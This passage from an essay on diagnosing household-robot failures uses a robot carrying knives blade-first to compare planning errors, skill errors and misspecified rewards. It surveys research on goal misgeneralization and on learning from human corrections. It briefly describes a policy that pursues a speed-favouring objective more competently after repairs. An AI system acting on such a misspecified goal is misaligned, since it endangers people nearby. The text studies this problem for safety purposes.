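Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of the problem. They treat behaviour $\pi$ as the product of a reward $R$ and a planning algorithm $p$ that turns the reward into behaviour:

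$$\pi = p(R)$$

For a robot, $p$ would include both the planner and the skills. Many pairs of $p$ and $R$ give the same behaviour. For example, an agent that maximises $R$ acts exactly like one that minimises $-R$. A robot that was trained to be careful but has poor wrist control could carry knives the same way as one that has good wrist control but was not trained to be careful. Armstrong and Mindermann show that neither observing the agent in more environments nor preferring the simplest pair settles which pair is right, so some assumption about what the agent values has to come from elsewhere.

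Their paper is about inferring what people want from what they do. An engineer has an advantage with a robot because she can read and change its reward function, instructions and training data.

### What each explanation predicts

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) distinguishes a wrong goal from a missing ability by changing the agent's situation. In one example, a simulated agent learns to reach a target on a grid. An agent that learned the wrong goal and one that only memorised a route would both reach the target in the original layout. The first travels competently to the wrong place if the target moves, and the second gets stuck if the starting point moves.

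The engineer can vary the knife task in the same way. The table gives the most likely result under each explanation, assuming only one is true.

| Change | Planner omitted a step | Skill turns the wrist badly | Nobody stated the preference | Training rewarded speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer adds a step for turning the blade back | Blade points back | Blade ends at the wrong angle | Blade points back | The robot may rush or undo the turn |
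| The user asks for the blade to point back | Planner may omit the step again | Blade ends at the wrong angle | Blade points back | The robot may carry it the usual way |
| The knife lies so that the safe grasp is quickest | Depends on the skill's usual grasp | Same error in the angle | Depends on the skill's usual grasp | Blade points back |
| The robot carries hot soup past people | No particular problem | No particular problem | Safe if someone stated a rule for soup | The robot hurries or passes too close |

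An engineer would probably try to fix the problem by adding the step first, but this is a poor test because it gives the same result whether the planner ignored a rule or never received one. Changing the knife's position is more informative, since only the speed explanation predicts that the danger will disappear when the safe grasp saves time.

The second row requires a careful reading of failures. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) tests vision-language-action models and separates trials in which the robot followed the instruction from trials in which it carried out a well-learned training task instead. It also has a category for robots that stayed idle or showed no clear choice of object. If the knife robot is told to "point the blade backwards" and smoothly repeats its usual motion, its training is a more likely cause than the wording of the request. If it starts to turn the blade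 but stops at an odd angle, the more likely cause is its wrist skill.

It is also useful to repeat the task with no people nearby. *Embodiment Meets Environment* (2026) describes a robot arm that turns a knife's blade away and keeps its distance when a person approaches, but sets no rule for the blade's direction when the person is far away. If the household robot held the knife the same way in an empty kitchen and a crowded one, the engineer would learn that people's presence has no effect on its grip, but not why.

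More than one explanation may also be true. If nobody states a preference for the blade's direction, the grasping skill determines it, and a skill trained for speed will use the quickest grasp. Stating the preference would then stop the blade-first carrying without changing the training that produced it.

### Is the objective a third source of failure?

One proposal is to add the objective to the list of sources, beside the plan and the skills. The objective is whatever the robot's instructions, success conditions and rewards favour. In the knife case, the planner might follow its instructions and the skill might match its description, while both serve an objective that leaves out the people in the room.

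The taxonomies of Pacaud and colleagues, Lu and colleagues, and *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* have no such category. The blade incident would probably count as unsafe motion under the scheme of Domae and colleagues, and therefore as an execution failure, whatever its cause.

*AgentRx* (2026), which diagnoses failures of software agents, has a category called "Intent-Plan Misalignment" that includes what is, by the definitions used here, a planning failure. In this example, a customer-service agent correctly aims to cancel only a garden hose, but it wrongly believes the rules let it cancel part of an order, and it cancels the whole order.

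The main objection to counting the objective as a third source is that it can hurt people only through the robot's plans and movements. On this view, every dangerous pass with the knife involves either a step missing from the plan or a motion that should have been different, so planning and execution already cover every case. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) comes close to this view by placing violations of people's values in the robot's reasoning, in its actions, or in a mismatch between the two.

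An agent's goals can also be hard to separate from its abilities. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses agents that plan by proposing intermediate targets and estimating whether those targets are reachable. Correcting false estimates makes the agents both more capable and less likely to favour a bad target.

The labels "planning" and "execution" identify where an error appeared, but they don't explain why it might happen again. Suppose the engineer adds a step for turning knives around. That solves the problem if the planner had simply missed the step. But if the planner left it out because training rewarded speed, the robot may next carry scissors point-first, and then brush past a child with hot soup. The first would be labeled a planning error because the plan lacks a step, and the second an execution error because a skill moves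 too fast, even though the same reward caused both.

*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* supports the reply in one respect, because its mismatch category includes correct behaviour for the wrong internal reasons. For example, a robot trained for speed might carry a knife safely because the safe grasp happened to be the quickest. The plan and motion are both fine in that run, but the robot will be dangerous when the knife lies the other way round.

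The risk of this reply is that an engineer could blame almost any failure on the objective. If a gripper drops a mug, she could claim that training did not reward a firm grip enough. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) suggests a limit. It attributes a failure to a wrong goal only if the system has the abilities needed for the intended goal but its behaviour is consistent with a different one. Otherwise, the failure is one of capability. The paper is about systems that learn a wrong goal from a correct specification, whereas the knife robot's reward was wrong from the start, but the test suits both. Under this rule, the engineer would blame the objective only if the robot can carry a knife blade-back and its other behaviour also favours speed.

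The two sides answer different questions, so an engineer who has to pick one of three labels would lose information. She could record the stage where the error appeared and, separately, whether the objective explains it. For the knife, she might write "planning: no step for turning the blade" and, beside it, "reward omits people". The second entry is worth adding only if it helps predict problems that the first does not, such as the soup.

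### Repairs that hide the pattern

Fixing each failure at the stage where it appears can make a wrong objective harder to notice. After the new step is added, complaints about knives stop. The scissors incident is recorded as a separate planning failure and the soup incident as an execution failure, perhaps on different teams' lists. Each label may be right, but a monthly count by stage wouldn't show that the incidents are related.

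A repair can also make the robot better at pursuing the wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a policy that plans with a model of how the world responds to its actions. Improving that model would normally reduce incompetent behaviour, but if the reward used in planning is biased, it could make the policy pursue the wrong goal more competently.

Even a rewritten reward may not account for harm to people. AHA's explanations can guide the rewriting, but Duan and colleagues acknowledge that these explanations stay close to the failures in AHA's training data, none of which involves such harm.

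A small example shows how this could go wrong. Suppose the reward is

$$R = S - cT$$

where $S$ is 1 if the robot delivers the knife and 0 otherwise, $T$ is the time in seconds, and $c$ is the penalty per second. The robot often drops the knife, and a diagnostic model attributes this to a weak grasp. The revised reward adds a bonus $b$ for grasp quality $G$:

$$R' = S + bG - cT$$

If a safe carry takes two seconds longer than a blade-first carry and the grasps are equally firm, the safe carry scores $2c$ less under both rewards. The revision may eliminate the drops, but the robot would then carry more knives past people, still blade-first. To change the robot's choice, the reward would need a penalty greater than $2c$ for pointing the blade at someone.

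### Corrections that fit none of the robot's objectives

If a person grabs a robot's arm and turns the blade it is holding away, that correction is evidence about something the robot fails to account for. Many learning methods, however, assume that the person is correcting something the robot already represents. A robot that represents only its height above the table might then interpret the turn as a request to move lower.

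Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, give the robot a way to detect that none of its possible objectives explains what the person did. The robot scores a path $\mathbf{x}$ by features $\Phi(\mathbf{x})$, such as distance from a laptop, and weights $\theta$ that represent how much the person cares about each. It models the person as choosing paths with probability

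$$P(\mathbf{x} \mid \theta, \beta) \propto e^{-\beta\, \theta^{\top}\Phi(\mathbf{x})}$$

A high $\beta$ means the person's choices fit the objective $\theta$ closely, and $\beta = 0$ means they look random. Earlier methods usually fixed $\beta$ in advance, but Bobu and colleagues estimate it together with $\theta$. If $\beta$ is low for every $\theta$, the robot probably lacks the feature the person cares about.

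In one experiment, 12 people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot had features for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When people kept the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the right objective. When they kept it away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, confidence was low for every objective.

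For a physical correction, the robot compares the person's push $u_H$ with the gentlest push $u_H^*$ that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

$$\hat{\beta} = \frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\lVert u_H \rVert^2 - \lVert u_H^* \rVert^2\right)}$$

Here $k$ is the number of dimensions in the push and $\lambda$ is the weight on effort. Suppose $k = 7$, $\lambda = 1$ and the person's squared effort is 10. If the gentlest equivalent push has a squared effort of 9, $\hat{\beta}$ is 3.5. If it has a squared effort of 1, $\hat{\beta}$ falls to about 0.39. Turning a knife around might lower the arm slightly, but a light downward push would have lowered it just as much. If the robot models only height, the turn looks like wasted effort, which suggests that the person meant something else.

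The robot then learns less from corrections that it probably cannot explain. If $q$ is the estimated probability that the correction concerns a known feature, and the correction changes the features by $\Delta\Phi$, the new weights are

$$\hat{\theta}' = \hat{\theta} - \alpha\, q\, \Delta\Phi$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the update. Bobu and colleagues tested this rule with 12 participants on four tasks, two of which resemble the knife case because the robot held a cup at the wrong angle. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, its final behaviour was significantly closer to the target than with a fixed $\beta$ ($p = 0.001$). When it had the feature, the two methods performed about equally well.

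The method mainly prevents the robot from learning the wrong lesson, but does not identify the missing feature. Bobu and colleagues suggest that the robot could stop and ask for clarification, or that a robot assisting someone could discard corrections it cannot explain. Discarding them would be a bad choice for the knife, because the person would turn the blade away and the robot would point it forward again on the next trip. The robot should at least record the discarded correction for the engineer.

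A robot can also fail to detect that it lacks a feature when demonstrations happen to fit one it already has. With a different starting position, some people who were protecting their own bodies happened to keep the cup away from the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that they cared about the laptop. Demonstrations that passed close to the laptop lowered its confidence, so varied demonstrations help.

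*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) proposes using the timing and position of corrections to help infer a person's goal. But *Q-OIL* (2026) finds that people tend to intervene when a robot's progress stalls, and that their corrections are imperfect. If nobody stops a robot that is carrying a knife quickly across a kitchen, the engineer shouldn't take that as approval, because people may not intervene while the robot is making good progress.

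### Finding out which feature matters

Sometimes the robot has the right feature but never learned that people care about it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, model each demonstration $\tau$ as having probability

$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\, \theta_i\, \phi_i(\tau)\Big)$$

where $\theta_i$ is how much feature $\phi_i$ matters to the person and $\beta_i$ is how much attention the person paid to it while demonstrating. Only the product of the two appears in the formula. If people taught the robot to carry knives with the blade pointing in all directions, they may not have cared about the direction, or they may have been concentrating on something else. The demonstrations cannot settle which.

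The system looks for relevant features that vary unusually widely across demonstrations and asks about them, for example by saying, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop." It then gives the feature it named more weight in the new demonstrations.

In a study with 12 people and a real arm, naming the feature improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a normalised scale. New demonstrations lowered it by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 when people had watched the robot's current behaviour. But most of the advantage came from the weighting, and the differences were no longer significant when the researchers applied the same weighting to all three conditions. The robot's question always named the right feature, so the study did not test how well the system finds that feature.

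The participants who watched the robot often misidentified the feature it had failed to learn, even though the researchers had told them all four objectives. Someone who complains about a robot may likewise be right that its behaviour is dangerous but wrong about what needs to change.

Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, let a person correct a robot by changing the scene instead of the robot's motion. Moving the robot's arm away from a laptop also changes the arm's posture, path length and distance from everything else. If the robot repeats the same motion and the person moves only the laptop, the laptop is the only possible explanation for the correction. In a test with a cup beside the laptop, none of their models learned from corrections to the robot's motion that the laptop was what mattered. With scene edits, one model came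 close to the correct answer, while two others marked too wide an area as dangerous. The researchers made all the edits themselves, so the test doesn't show how well ordinary users would do.

In the knife example, a user could replay the same trip in a virtual scene with a spoon in the gripper, or with the people standing behind the robot. If both changes made the trip acceptable, the concern would be that a sharp object was pointing at someone, rather than speed or distance alone.

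Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, also change the scene, but use a program to find the change. After a failure, the user demonstrates the desired behaviour once. The program then searches for the smallest edit to the scene that would make the robot's existing policy behave similarly:

$$\min_{\Delta\phi}\ (\text{number of features changed}) \quad \text{such that} \quad \lvert a_t^{\text{cf}} - a_t^{h} \rvert < \epsilon \ \text{ for every } t$$

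Here $\Delta\phi$ is the edit, $a_t^{\text{cf}}$ is the policy's action in the edited scene, $a_t^{h}$ is the person's action, and $\epsilon$ is the allowed difference. Peng and colleagues call the result a counterfactual demonstration. (*Mulligan* (2026) uses the same term for a human demonstration of the whole task from the state where the robot started and failed.)

Suppose a robot crashes while fetching a glass mug but would have fetched a ceramic one. The user sees both runs and decides whether the material should matter. If it shouldn't, the program creates copies of the user's demonstration with other materials and retrains the policy on them.

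In a pilot study with five participants, none identified the relevant features above chance from the failed behaviour alone. The main study collected 240 responses from 20 people in three simulated settings, and counterfactual demonstrations significantly improved their accuracy in all three ($p < 0.001$). When a feature mattered to the assigned task, such as the colour in "go to the blue object", participants correctly refused to treat it as irrelevant 79% of the time. The researchers assigned these goals, so this figure measures how well people apply a stated preference, not how well they discover their own.

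The method depends on a list of features, a program that can edit them realistically, and an exhaustive search. In the knife case, it might show that the robot turns a black-handled knife around but not a red-handled one, which would suggest that the robot has the skill but fails to recognise when to use it. If no edit makes the robot point the blade backwards, the policy may never have learned to do this, or the list may lack the feature that matters.

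### Connecting these methods to stage attribution

None of these researchers combined their method with a program that attributes failures to planning or execution, and no published system appears to do both. Bobu and colleagues' robot computes a whole path from one objective, so it has no written plan to check. Peng and colleagues treat the policy as a black box. Pacaud and colleagues' model cannot check whether the instructions left something out.

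These methods could be combined so that a person's correction triggers a diagnosis even when every subgoal has succeeded. The program would check the plan and the skills against their descriptions, then estimate whether any known objective explains the correction. If none does, it could ask the person about the scene before anyone rewrites the plan or retrains the wrist motion.

Building this for a household robot would be difficult. Bobu and colleagues tested their method with only a few features and acknowledge that having more features makes it easier to explain a correction wrongly. A kitchen has many features, and a language-model planner may have no explicit weights for any of them. Researchers would also need test cases in which they know the objective is at fault. They could create some by training the same robot with and without a penalty for pointing blades at people. They could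 then check whether the program distinguishes the resulting failures from those caused by a missing step or a faulty wrist.
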